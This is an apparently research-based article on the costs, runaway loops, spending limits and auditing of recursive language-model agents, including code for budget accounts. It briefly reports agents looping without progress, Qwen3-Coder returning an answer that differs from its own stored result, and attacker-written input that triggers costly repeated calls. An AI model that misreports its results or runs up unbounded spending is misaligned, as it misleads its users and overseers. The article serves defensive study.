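Going from depth 1 to depth 2 multiplied the mean cost by at most 2.6, for GPT-5 on OOLONG, far less than the hundredfold growth in the worked example. On BrowseComp-Plus, it nearly halved GPT-5's mean cost. Probably most children were plain calls, or the children with code sessions made few calls of their own. GPT-5's depth-3 figures for BrowseComp-Plus and OOLONG are identical, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

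The spread in cost is more worrying than the averages. GPT-5 working alone on OOLONG cost an average of $0.14, with a standard deviation of only $0.02, so its cost was easy to predict. As an RLM at depth 2, it averaged $1.10 with a standard deviation of $3.25. Because costs can't be negative, a standard deviation that large with a mean that low implies that at least one run cost more than $10.

### Why a budget based on the median fails

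Zhang and colleagues found that the median RLM run was cheaper than the median run of the model alone, although the RLM usually cost more on average. They attribute the difference to a few very expensive runs in which the RLM struggled to find an answer. Their plots of the 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles show ordinary costs in the middle and a sharp rise at the top.

For OOLONG at depth 2, the published mean and SD would match 48 of the 50 runs costing $0.44 each and two costing $17 each, though many other combinations are possible. A manager who budgets 50 times the median would set aside $22, but the bill would be $55.

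A small trial may not reveal the problem. If 4% of runs are this expensive, a trial of ten questions has a 66% chance of including none of them. Every run in that trial would cost $0.44, so the system would look cheap and predictable.

The median would also be a poor limit for each run, because about half of all runs cost more. The mean is the right starting point for a total budget, with a margin that depends on the number of questions. With a mean of $1.10 and an SD of $3.25 per question, 50 questions would cost about $55 with an SD of $23. A thousand would cost about $1,100 with an SD of $103, which is much easier to plan for because the SD is a smaller share of the total.

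Token use varies a lot between runs even when agents don't delegate. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, the longest of four runs on the same problem typically used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, and some runs used 30 times as many as others on the same task. Recursion can reduce or increase this variation. If a hundred subcalls vary independently, the high and low token counts largely balance out. But if the root decides to send one line per subcall, that decision affects every call below it, so its effect doesn't balance out.

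The extra spending didn't reliably improve the answers either. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. The expensive runs viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. An agent that doesn't detect when a problem is too hard for it will often use the most tokens on the problems it is least likely to solve. Models used more tokens on problems that all of them failed than on problems that all of them solved, by about two million for Kimi K2 and less than half a million for GPT-5.

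Asking the model to estimate its token use in advance helps only a little. Bai and colleagues let agents inspect each problem and then predict how many tokens they would use. The predictions correlated with actual use at 0.39 at most, where 1 is a perfect match, and every model underestimated its use. Experts' time estimates were also a weak guide to token use. Of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

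A better task description lowers average token use but doesn't make the use in each run more predictable. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) compared full specifications of coding problems with plain prose descriptions of the same problems. The plain versions raised token use by 29.7%, while the variation between runs stayed about the same. Vague instructions from a root may therefore increase the token use of each child, though the experiment used single agents and did not test delegation.

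### One subcall per line

The model determines how many subcalls a run makes, and the number varies widely between models. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues examined, GPT-5 made on the order of ten subcalls for a simple task, while Qwen3-Coder made hundreds or thousands. In one OOLONG run, Qwen3-Coder wrote a function that used a separate subcall for each line of a 3,182-question input.

The instructions may have encouraged this. They tell both models to query other models "as much as possible", but also suggest checking whether a few large subcalls would be enough. GPT-5 apparently followed the second instruction more closely. For Qwen3-Coder, Zhang and colleagues added a warning that subcalls are expensive and a recommendation to put about 200,000 characters in each.

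The warning then gives an example that conflicts with the recommended size, in which the model splits 1,000 lines into groups of five and makes 200 subcalls. The 3,182-question input, which probably runs to about 300,000 characters, would take two subcalls at the recommended size and 637 in groups of five. Even with the warning, Qwen3-Coder averaged about 500 subcalls in its correct OOLONG runs. That is close to the 637 expected from following the example, but the published results don't show whether the example was the cause.

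Error handling can also add calls that the model didn't plan. In the same OOLONG run, Qwen3-Coder eventually put the questions into batches of 30 and stopped after the first 1,000, which should take 34 subcalls. However, if a batch produced any error, its code asked about each question in that batch separately. Twelve failed batches would raise the total from 34 to 394. The trace shows 382 subcalls at that stage, and Zhang and colleagues think far fewer would have been enough.

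Yet the whole run cost $0.38, or about a tenth of a cent per subcall. The OOLONG-Pairs run in which Qwen3-Coder kept redoing a finished answer cost $1.12, even though its first pass through the data took only eight subcalls. The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of token use or dollar cost. It matters more for running time when the calls run one after another.

Although GPT-5 sometimes makes fewer subcalls than other models, on BrowseComp-Plus it made more than any other model in the study. A subcall limit chosen by watching one model on one task could therefore be far too high or too low for another model or task.

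Training can change these habits, but a poorly designed reward could make them worse. Gandhi and colleagues reward each agent for completing its own task and, in some experiments, add a bonus for its children's success. The bonus depends on the share of children that succeed, so an agent whose twenty children all succeed gets the same bonus as an agent whose two children both succeed. If the bonus depended on the number of successes instead, the model could raise its reward by starting children it didn't need. The reward still includes no penalty for token use, so it doesn't directly train the model to use fewer tokens.

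### Where delegation saves money

An RLM can save money when most of the input is irrelevant. On BrowseComp-Plus, the depth-1 RLM averaged $0.99 per question, while Zhang and colleagues estimated that having GPT-5-mini read every document would cost $1.50 to $2.75. The comparison is hypothetical because the documents don't all fit in GPT-5-mini's context window, but the estimate is a reasonable price for reading them in pieces.

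Most of that saving came from searching the input with code, while subcalls raised the cost. Without subcalls, GPT-5 averaged $0.44 per question. Over 150 questions, subcalls cost an extra $82.50 and produced five more correct answers, or $16.50 per additional answer.

On OOLONG-Pairs, subcalls improved the answers and lowered GPT-5's average cost from $0.69 to $0.33. A root that can't delegate may use many turns of an expensive model on rules for labelling questions that a cheap model could label by reading them.

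RLMs also compare well with some other ways of handling long inputs. With Qwen3-Coder on BrowseComp-Plus, the depth-1 RLM scored 44.7 and cost $0.84 per question, while an agent that repeatedly summarised the documents scored 38.0 and cost $8.98. Unlike the RLM, the summarising agent had to read every document, relevant or not.

The choice is less clear for OOLONG. The depth-1 RLM gave better answers than GPT-5 alone, but it cost three times as much, and the cost was much less predictable.

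### Costs outside the laboratory

Anthropic reported in June 2025 that its agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. By those figures, a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. These ratios depend heavily on the task. Bai and colleagues found that a coding agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code.

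In return, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. Anthropic also found that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. By contrast, expensive coding runs were no more accurate, possibly because an agent that reopens the same file gets little new information, whereas a search that covers more sources has more chances to find an obscure fact. The BrowseComp and coding results are both correlations, so neither shows what would happen if someone gave an agent a larger budget.

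Like Qwen3-Coder, early versions of Anthropic's system fanned out too widely, starting 50 subagents for simple queries. Anthropic responded by adding rough quotas to the prompt. A simple factual question gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison gets two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each (20 to 60 in total), and complex research can use more than ten subagents. Anthropic's documentation says its coding agent, Claude Code, now shows subscribers what percentage of their recent usage came from subagents.

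Reports on company spending cover AI tools and agents in general, so they can't show how much of the cost comes from recursion. Mint reported in 2026 that Uber had used up its annual AI budget in four months and had limited employees to $1,500 a month for each coding tool. In data from Ramp, a corporate card provider, the 1% of customers with the highest spending per employee averaged about $7,450 per employee a month, compared with $11 for the median customer. More recent Ramp data in IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* show spending growth slowing while token use continues to rise, mainly because competition has lowered prices. An executive at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton told IT Brew that some customers spend more on agents that monitor other agents than they first spent on the application itself.

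In *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, the developer rulestack describes an extreme case in which a single prompt kept an agent running for 23 hours. Nobody appears to have checked this account independently. rulestack attributes 2.34 billion of the tokens, about two-thirds, to 22 long-lived "teammates", subagents that kept working instead of returning one answer and closing. rulestack also reports a median run of 79.8 million tokens, 97% of them read from the cache at a reduced price. If these figures are right, the 23-hour run used about 45 times as many tokens as the median.

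## Limits that stop a runaway run

A run of 10,505 calls is expensive, but it ends. Fixed limits on turns, fan-out and depth make it possible to calculate the largest possible number of calls before the run begins. A run with no maximum continues until a model marks the work as finished. If that never happens, the run stops only when somebody notices or the money runs out.

To stop a runaway run, a limit on calls, time or money must cover the steps that repeat, and the model's output must not be able to lift it. The published RLM algorithm has no such limit, because it allows any number of subcalls, though Zhang and colleagues say one would usually want to limit the turns at every level of recursion.

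Even a limit on turns isn't enough, because a single turn can contain an endless loop. Suppose the root writes this:

```
answer = llm_query(question + text)
while "yes" not in llm_query("Is this complete? " + answer):
    answer = llm_query("Improve this answer: " + answer)
```

If the checking subcall's reply never passes the test for "yes", the code never finishes and the root never reaches its second turn. This happens even if the subcall always replies "Yes", because the test is case-sensitive.

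### Loops that only the model can end

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of failure an infinite agentic loop, defined as a feedback path that repeatedly triggers costly actions, or keeps adding to the agent's stored state, without an effective bound. "Infinite" means that the code allows the loop to continue forever. Many of these loops will still end normally on most days, because the model eventually gives the reply that stops them.

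Their main example comes from bisheng, an open-source project with a function for calling models from Moonshot AI. In simplified form, the function does this:

```
finish_reason = None
while finish_reason is None or finish_reason == "tool_calls":
    reply = model(messages)
    finish_reason = reply.finish_reason
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        if call.name == "$web_search":
            messages.append(reply)
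            messages.append(tool_message(call))
        else:
            break
return reply
```

Each reply has a `finish_reason` label, which is "tool_calls" when the model requests a tool. After each web search request, the code adds two messages to the history and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model stops requesting searches, so the model's output determines whether it continues. Nothing limits the number of searches or the running time, and each call costs more than the last because the history keeps growing.

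The `break` exits only the inner `for` loop. If the model calls any tool other than web search, the code adds nothing to the history and sends the same messages again.

Other loops began as attempts to handle errors. The planner in a project called LiteRAG keeps asking a model for a plan until the code can read the result. It discards the error message each time, so the model gets the same request even if it keeps making the same formatting mistake. A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA adds "Respond with a real output." to the conversation after an empty reply and tries again, with no limit on attempts.

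### How IAL-Scan finds them

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a tool that looks for these loops by reading a project's Python files without running them. It first records the loops, model calls, tool calls, limits, exits and places where the program adds to its stored state. It then connects the loops, calls and state changes in a graph whose links show which step can lead to which.

A program can loop even if its code contains no visible loop. With LangGraph, a library for building agents as graphs of steps, a developer can create a loop by linking step A to step B and step B back to step A. IAL-Scan therefore includes models of eight agent frameworks, which it uses to work out what such links do when the program runs.

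Next, the tool searches the graph for groups of steps in which every step can reach every other step. It keeps a group if the agent can enter it and it leads to costly actions or growing state. In bisheng, the path runs from the `while` loop to the model call, then to the lines that extend the history, and back to the loop.

For each path, the tool works out what controls the repetition, such as fixed code, a model's reply, a tool's result or an error. It then checks whether a limit applies to the whole path. In bisheng, it finds an exit but doesn't count it as a limit because the exit depends on the model's reply. Finally, the language model GPT-5.5 reviews the uncertain cases and discards those that the code appears to limit.

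Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public agent projects. It found 340 possible loops, and 74 remained after GPT-5.5's review. Two of the researchers inspected each of the 74 and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The other six were real loops with limits that the tool had missed. The most common type of failure, with 17 cases, was an unlimited retry after an error.

### Why 47 projects is only a minimum

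Forty-seven projects out of 6,549 is 0.7%, but this isn't an estimate of how many agents can loop forever, because IAL-Scan detects only loops that are visible in the structure of the code. It can't detect an agent that keeps working without making progress if nothing in the code shows that this could happen.

The number of structural loops IAL-Scan missed is also unknown. Hou and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex and a simpler GPT-5.5 system search for the same failures, then reviewed the results and found seven that IAL-Scan had missed. But they ran this comparison only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found a possible loop, and did not check the other 6,285 for misses. GPT-5.5's review also varied between runs, with two repeats keeping only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures.

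The study doesn't show how often these loops run away in practice, either, because the researchers judged the code rather than watching it run. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed reports of agents exceeding their budgets, taken from the public issue trackers of 21 projects. The most expensive overrun cost one user about $2,150. Khan chose projects partly because they had such problems, so the reports don't show how often agents in general exceed their budgets.

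RLMs pose another problem for tools like IAL-Scan, which are designed for code that developers finish before anyone uses it. An RLM writes new code on every turn, so no scan beforehand could have found the loop that waits for "yes". The limit has to be inside `llm_query`, the function that all such code must call.

### A turn limit on each agent doesn't limit the tree

Most large frameworks let developers limit repetition. Hou and colleagues list `max_iterations` in LangChain, `max_iter` in CrewAI, `max_turns` in the OpenAI Agents SDK, the recursion limit in LangGraph and the termination conditions in AutoGen. According to LangChain's documentation, turning off its limit could cause an infinite loop. Developers sometimes leave these limits out or attach them to the wrong part of the program.

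Suppose a writing agent may take ten turns per attempt, and an evaluator sends its draft back until the draft is good enough. Each new attempt resets the turn count, so the limit doesn't cap the number of attempts, which depends on the evaluator. If the evaluator rejects 50 drafts, the writing agent may have spent up to 500 turns on them without exceeding its limit.

Delegation has the same effect. In the 10,505-call run, no agent takes more than five turns. Adding limits on depth and fan-out makes the total finite, but the maximum may still cost far more than anyone wants to pay. The surest way to control the bill is to track spending directly.

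Not every framework makes this possible. Khan's catalogue includes 28 cases where maintainers acknowledged a missing or broken budget control. Cloud providers offer some protection. For example, Amazon's Bedrock can cut off a session that exceeds its budget, but according to Khan it can't set separate budgets for agents within a session or cover calls to other providers.

### Dividing the money

A parent can give each child an allowance. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that the total stays under control if every parent follows this rule:

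```
own spending + sum of children's allowances ≤ own allowance
```

If every agent also stays within its allowance, the whole tree can't spend more than the root's allowance, however many times agents retry. For example, a root with $2.00 could spend 30 cents itself and give 17 children 10 cents each. Any grandchildren would have to share their parent's 10 cents.

Fixed allowances waste money when children need different amounts. One child may fail because it needs 12 cents while another finishes with five cents unused. A single budget for the whole run avoids this, but one child could spend it all. *Agent libOS* (2026) combines the two by charging each cost to the process that incurred it and to all of that process's ancestors. A child can have its own limit, and its spending still counts towards the run's limit.

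### A two-dollar run

A shared account can be quite simple. This version of `llm_query`, in outline, checks the account before every subcall:

```
def llm_query(prompt):
    if prompt in answers:
        return answers[prompt]
    most = highest_cost(prompt, MAX_REPLY)
    with lock:
        if calls >= MAX_CALLS or time() > DEADLINE or most > available:
            raise OutOfBudget
        calls += 1
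        available -= most
    reply, cost = model(prompt, MAX_REPLY)
    with lock:
        available += most - cost
    answers[prompt] = reply
    return reply
```

Suppose a company with 3,000 customer letters wants to know how many are complaints, and will pay no more than $2.00. The procedure is as follows:

1. Open one account for the run. The root's turns and all subcalls draw on it, including any that a child starts through `rlm_query`.
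2. Hold back 20 cents for the final answer, which leaves $1.80 available. The amount has to cover the root's longest possible history, because the root rereads its history on every turn.
3. Set the other limits. This run allows one level of subcalls, 400 calls in total, 20 at a time, and ten minutes.
4. Before each subcall, reserve the most it could cost. If a batch of ten letters could cost up to 0.8 cents, the code deducts 0.8 cents before it calls the model.
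5. Afterwards, return what the call didn't use. If the batch actually cost half a cent, 0.3 cents go back into the account.
6. Store each answer, and return the stored copy if the same prompt comes up again.
7. Stop when further calls add nothing. In this case, that means when every letter has a valid label.

The 300 batches cost $1.50. Suppose the root then ignores the last rule and starts checking every label by asking again. Suppose also that its own turns, including the one in which it writes the checking code, have cost ten cents. That leaves 20 cents outside the reserve, but a full second pass would cost another $1.50. The account allows 39 more batches and blocks the fortieth. If the code chose those batches at random, the company would still get a useful check on 390 letters. The root then uses the reserve to write its answer.

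The lock makes the code check the balance and reserve money for one call at a time. Without it, 20 subcalls could check the balance at the same moment and all spend the same last 0.8 cents. In Khan's tests with several agents sharing a budget, the version without a lock overspent in all 30 trials, while three versions with proper controls never did.

The account must also be outside the code session the model controls. Otherwise, the model's code could raise the limit with a line such as `available = 100`, perhaps by accidentally reusing a variable name. If a call fails and its cost is unclear, the code above leaves the full reservation deducted. *Agent libOS* uses a similar rule.

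The highest possible cost of a call can be hard to calculate. Khan's default method estimates it cautiously from the length of the text and typically reserves four to six times what the call ends up costing. If the method reserved five times the actual cost, this run would need at least 50 cents available to start 20 batches at once. Counting tokens with the provider's tokenizer nearly eliminates the excess but adds about one to two seconds to each call. For models that reason before answering, the estimate can also be too low, because the provider may charge for hidden reasoning that the limit on the reply doesn't cover. Khan recommends setting the provider's separate limit on reasoning for these models.

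When answers are stored, the root can't check a result by sending exactly the same prompt again, because it gets back the stored answer and the two always match. Checks need to bypass the store to get a new answer.

For a search, the stopping rule might be three attempts in a row, each with different search terms, that return no new passage.

The savings from a cost limit depend on how costs vary across runs. In the earlier example of 50 OOLONG questions, two runs cost $17 each. A limit of $2.00 per run would reduce the total from about $55 to about $25, but those two questions would probably end with partial answers or none.

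### When the money runs out halfway

A limit that keeps a run from becoming expensive can also make its answer misleading. Suppose the letters are longer than expected, and the account reaches its limit after subcalls have labelled 1,700 of the 3,000. The code counts 620 complaints, and the root returns "620". That is correct for the letters read, but the company will assume that it covers all 3,000 and conclude that 21% are complaints, when the rate among the labelled letters is 36%.

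The code should therefore return the number of letters read along with the complaint count, and the final answer should include both, as in "620 complaints in the 1,700 letters read; 1,300 unread". Including both shouldn't be left to the root, which might omit the number read.

If the agent read the letters in random order, the company can estimate the total as 620 × 3,000 / 1,700, or about 1,094 complaints. If it read them by date, the estimate could be badly wrong, since the unread letters might all come from the month after a product recall. Shuffling the letters before the first call takes almost no compute.

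The account can also bias a shuffled sample near the end of a pass. When little money is left, the code refuses batches of long letters but still accepts batches of short ones. If angry customers write longer letters, the agent will undercount complaints. Ending the pass at the first refusal reduces this bias.

A system that keeps no money in reserve may return whatever it has when the budget runs out. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that assigns work to other model calls under a fixed budget. The system warns the agent in its instructions that if it doesn't finish in time, its latest output will be submitted, even though that may not be the answer it prefers. To prevent this, the system reports the remaining budget each time the agent uses another tenth, and orders it to finish once it has used nine tenths.

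### Telling the model what is left

A hard cap limits the cost of a run but doesn't help the model use its budget well. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents do better when they know how much of their budget is left. The agents answered difficult questions by searching the web and opening pages, with up to 100 uses of each tool. In one version, a short message after each tool result told them how many uses they had made and how many remained. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points.

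A separate comparison used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp:

| Limit on each tool | Budget messages | Accuracy | Average searches | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

With the messages and a limit of ten, the agent did about as well as it had with a limit of 100, and cost 31% less. But when the limit stayed at ten, adding the messages raised the cost by 31%. The messages included the instruction to "make the best use of the available resources", and the agent used more of them. Telling a model its budget can therefore help it use the budget better, but may not reduce the cost.

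Models also estimate poorly how much more a run will cost. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents working without a limit on tasks such as fixing bugs and solving puzzles. They then showed each model the first part of its own runs and asked it to estimate the remaining cost or declare the task impossible. They tested five models, including GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.7, in four environments. In all 20 combinations, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it.

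On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. An agent that decides when to give up will therefore often stop too late.

Even though a model's warnings come late, stopping each run as soon as the model called the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If failed runs made up $30 of a $100 bill, the saving would be $8 to $19, before subtracting the cost of repeatedly asking the model for an estimate. The saving was close to zero on short search tasks, where runs usually ended before the model gave a warning.

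These experiments support both stating the remaining budget in the prompt and enforcing a hard cap in the code. The cap has to count the right things. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) sets separate budgets for tool calls and output tokens but does not count failed calls toward the tool budget, so only the token limit would stop an agent stuck on a broken tool.

### Running up someone else's bill

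An outsider can also cause an expensive run on purpose. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a list of the main security risks for applications built on language models. Its entry *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes "denial of wallet", in which an attacker makes so many requests to a pay-per-use service that its owner can't afford the bill. Unbounded consumption was tenth on the 2025 list, and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* places it sixth in the 2026 edition.

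Hou and colleagues assume an attacker who can provide ordinary input, such as a request, a document or a support ticket, but can't change the agent's code or settings. If that input affects what the model writes, what a tool returns or whether an error occurs, it may keep a loop going. A single request can set off thousands of calls, so the attacker doesn't need to send heavy traffic.

OWASP recommends limiting how many requests each user can make. This common defence works best when requests cost roughly the same, but one request to a recursive agent might cost 44 cents and another $17. Adding a budget for each run solves this, because 50 requests a day at no more than $2.00 each can't cost more than $100. OWASP also recommends timeouts, limits on queued and total actions, and designing systems to keep working in a reduced form under heavy load.

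A company shouldn't rely on one spending limit for all its users. An attacker could use it up, which would spare the company a large bill but shut everyone else out of the service. If each user has a separate account with its own limit, using up one doesn't block the others.

But limits on users don't help when the attacker isn't a user. Anyone can write to the company with the 3,000 letters, and the agent will read the new letter when an employee asks a question. If its text triggers repeated calls, their cost is charged to the employee's account, and the budget for that run limits how high the charge can go.

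## Why a recursive run is hard to audit

A budget limits what a run can cost, but it can't show whether the answer is right. Suppose a manager at the company with 300 customer letters doubts the answer that 112 are complaints, because she has read a stack of them and expected about 90. Someone now has to audit the run, which means working out from the trace how the agent reached its answer. The auditor wants to know:

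- Which letters support the figure of 112?
- If the figure is wrong, which call introduced the error?
- Would the figure change without that call?

### What gets lost between calls

The root's code might look like this:

```
total = 0
for batch in batches:
    labels = llm_query(ask + batch).split("\n")
    total = total + labels.count("complaint")
```

Each pass through the loop overwrites `labels`, so the session ends with a total and the labels for the last ten letters. To find the agent's label for letter 207, the auditor has to read the seventh line of the 21st subcall's reply. This works only if the trace includes every reply and the 21st has ten lines. If it has nine, the auditor can't be sure which letter the subcall skipped.

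Real runs have the same problem. In the OOLONG run that cost $0.38, Qwen3-Coder's code kept two running totals and overwrote the labels with every batch. It also counted the questions it sent rather than the labels it received, so a reply with too few labels could have lowered the totals without changing the reported number of questions. The final answer was correct, but it couldn't be confirmed from the variables left at the end.

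The reasoning is also scattered across the subcalls. In one run that Zhang and colleagues published, GPT-5 had to decide which of four statements about a 900,000-token code repository was right. It divided the repository into parts, asked subcalls to look for clues, and gave the clues to another subcall, which correctly chose statement 1 after reading only the clues. An auditor who wants the supporting lines of code has to work back from a single digit to the clues and then to the files. The correct answer is weak evidence that the clues were sound, because a guess would be right a quarter of the time.

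A run is also harder to audit when the root receives only part of an output. If the log stores only that part, the auditor can't check the rest. If it stores the full output without marking where it was cut, the auditor may assume that the root used a line it never received.

The amount of reading also makes a large run hard to audit. At one minute per call, an auditor could read 30 subcalls in half an hour but would need about 175 hours to read the 10,505-call run.

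### A finished list that never reached the user

The clearest published example is Qwen3-Coder's run on query 3 of OOLONG-Pairs, which cost $1.12. The input has 787 general-knowledge questions, each with a date and a user number. The task is to list every pair of users who have both asked at least one question about an abbreviation or about a "description and abstract concept". The run went as follows:

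1. The root printed the start of the input and a few lines to learn the format.
2. It sent the lines to subcalls in batches of up to 100 and stored the labels they returned.
3. Ordinary code grouped the labels by user, found 131 users who met the condition and formed every pair. With 131 users, there are 8,515 pairs. The code stored the formatted list in a variable called `final_result`.
4. The root tried to return its answer with `FINAL_VAR`, but the software didn't accept it.
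5. The root checked the pairs, printed the first and last of them, and printed some statistics.
6. It then went back to labelling the questions with new subcalls and rebuilding the list. It did this five times, with slight differences.
7. When the software asked for a final answer, the root wrote one out itself instead of returning a stored list. The answer was wrong.

Zhang and colleagues think the return in step 4 failed because they hadn't tuned the instructions for Qwen3-Coder and nobody had trained it to work as an RLM. A more specific possibility is that Qwen3-Coder put its final answer inside code, which the instructions forbid, and the software ignored the answer. A published snippet from an OOLONG-Pairs run has `FINAL_VAR` at the end of a code block.

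The answer the user received didn't come from the sensible batches, working code and repeated checks in this trace, but someone who read the trace from the beginning might well trust the result because of them. The stored lists could also have been wrong, since they depended on labels that the trace doesn't verify. Checking the subcalls' labels would show whether the lists were right, but it wouldn't explain why the root wrote something else.

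An auditor should therefore start by comparing the final answer with the variables. For query 3, a few lines of code could check whether the two lists contain the same pairs. The problem also occurs outside RLMs. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 runs by another system, a content filter had stopped the lead agent and the surrounding software had then issued an answer that no agent wrote.

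### The crash at letter 300

Even when the final answer does come from the stored work, the first visible problem may be a long way from its cause. Suppose the root keeps all the labels in one list:

```
labels = []
for batch in batches:
    reply = llm_query(ask + batch)
    labels.extend(reply.split("\n"))
```

The fourth subcall skips letter 35 and returns nine labels for ten letters. Every later label is then one place too early, so letter 207 has the label that belongs to letter 208. Nothing looks wrong until the code reaches letter 300, finds no label and stops with an error.

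The error message points to the last letter, although the 30th subcall worked correctly. If the root responds by adding "other" to the end of the list, the error message disappears, but the labels are still misaligned. Of the 265 affected letters, the last has an invented label and the rest have labels meant for their neighbours. The total could be off by only one, so the manager wouldn't notice either. She might discover the problem months later, for example when the company apologises to a customer who had written to say thank you.

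An auditor who starts from the symptom has to ask at each step where the bad value came from. The step that first looks wrong may only have passed on an earlier error. The agent may also have made and corrected earlier mistakes, which look suspicious but did no harm.

### How often people and models find the faulty step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark to measure how well models can locate an error. Of its 184 failed runs, 126 came from CaptainAgent and are labelled algorithm-generated. The other 58, labelled hand-crafted, came from Magentic-One, a fixed team with a lead agent, a web browser, a file reader, a coder and a terminal operator.

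Human annotators read each run and identified the responsible agent and the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The work took many hours, and the annotators were unsure about some runs and disagreed about others. Their labels are expert opinions, because they judged what a correction would have done but didn't rerun the agents to test it.

In 2025, the best results were 53.5% for naming the agent that caused a failure and 14.2% for naming the exact step. On the hand-crafted runs, which are longer, the best step score was 8.77%. According to the project page for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, the reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 sometimes did worse than simpler methods.

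The agent score makes the task look easier than it is, because a method gets credit for naming the right agent even if it picks the wrong one of that agent's many steps (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026). The auditor of an RLM run needs to know which call failed, and the agent's name would hardly help because all 30 subcalls go to the same model with the same instructions.

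Newer methods organise the trace before they look for the error. The method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) starts at the step where the failure became visible and traces back through the steps that supplied its information. A model then reads those steps in order and marks where an error entered, spread or was corrected. The method also checks separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and the model judges which correction would have made the run succeed. The paper reports the best exact-step accuracy so far on Who&When, beating the previous best by 3.45 percentage points on hand-crafted runs and 4.40 points on algorithm-generated ones.

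### AgentScope and its 77.78%

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentScope, a system that works in three stages. It first turns the trace into a graph. Each step becomes a node with short notes on its purpose, reasoning, action and result, and links connect the steps that depend on each other.

AgentScope then checks the graph against a set of rules. Programmers call a condition that should always hold an invariant, and Bi and colleagues call theirs "neural invariants" because a language model judges whether each one holds. They cover ten kinds of failure, such as stopping too early, repeating steps without progress and overlooking information already in the history. One rule requires an action to match the purpose stated in the step before it:

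```
violation if, for some action step t:
    not aligned(purpose[t-1], action[t], tool[t], arguments[t])
```

Here `aligned` is a prompt that asks a model for a true-or-false answer. AgentScope keeps every violation as a candidate, and in the last stage a model chooses the one that best explains the failure.

Bi and colleagues compared AgentScope with two simple methods from the original Who&When study. "All at once" gives a model the whole trace and asks for the faulty step. "Step by step" shows it one step at a time, along with everything before it. They also built their own benchmark, AgentErrata, by inserting failures into 303 successful runs. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method found the exact step without seeing the correct answer to the original task:

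| Judge model | Method | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted | AgentErrata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All at once | 16.67 | 5.17 | 2.09 |
| GPT-4o | Step by step | 15.08 | 17.24 | 8.91 |
| GPT-4o | AgentScope | 28.57 | 22.41 | 30.03 |
| GPT-5.1 | All at once | 21.43 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.1 | Step by step | 25.40 | 24.14 | 1.32 |
| GPT-5.1 | AgentScope | 25.40 | 22.41 | 31.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | All at once | 26.98 | 3.57 | 0.66 |
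| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Step by step | 34.13 | 15.51 | 17.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | AgentScope | 36.51 | 25.86 | 34.98 |

AgentScope's best score on Who&When rises to 38.10% when DeepSeek-V3.2 is also given the correct answer. That is much better than the original 14.2%, but AgentScope still misses the exact step in more than three out of five runs. Some of the progress comes from newer models. On the algorithm-generated runs, the step-by-step method scored 15.08% with GPT-4o and 34.13% with DeepSeek-V3.2. With GPT-5.1, AgentScope tied with the step-by-step method on those runs and found one fewer error in the 58 hand-crafted ones. All three judge models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

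The paper also reports an accuracy of 77.78% when any answer within three steps of the right one counts as correct. This allowance is generous because half of the algorithm-generated runs have ten steps or fewer. In a ten-step run, always answering "step five" would count as correct for seven of the ten possible error locations. GPT-5.1 scored 79.37% by the same measure when it read the whole trace at once.

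AgentScope's large lead on AgentErrata is harder to interpret because Bi and colleagues inserted the same ten kinds of failure that AgentScope checks for, which probably gave it an advantage. On Who&When, the scoring may have been too harsh. The benchmark usually marks the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the one that did most to cause the failure. Many of GPT-5.1's answers that were marked wrong were later steps in the same chain of errors. Wang and colleagues also placed the origin of the error before the benchmark's official decisive step in 37 of 88 runs.

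Inserting errors on purpose avoids this argument, because the researchers know which step they changed. *ReCast* (2026) describes a larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, with 12,326 failed runs. Its creators inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept only those that then failed. However, the insertion can leave traces unrelated to the error. In one part of the benchmark, no reasoning appears after the inserted error, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that choosing the last step that contains reasoning finds the error there 99.7% of the time. A method could learn this shortcut and be unable to find the error in a natural failure.

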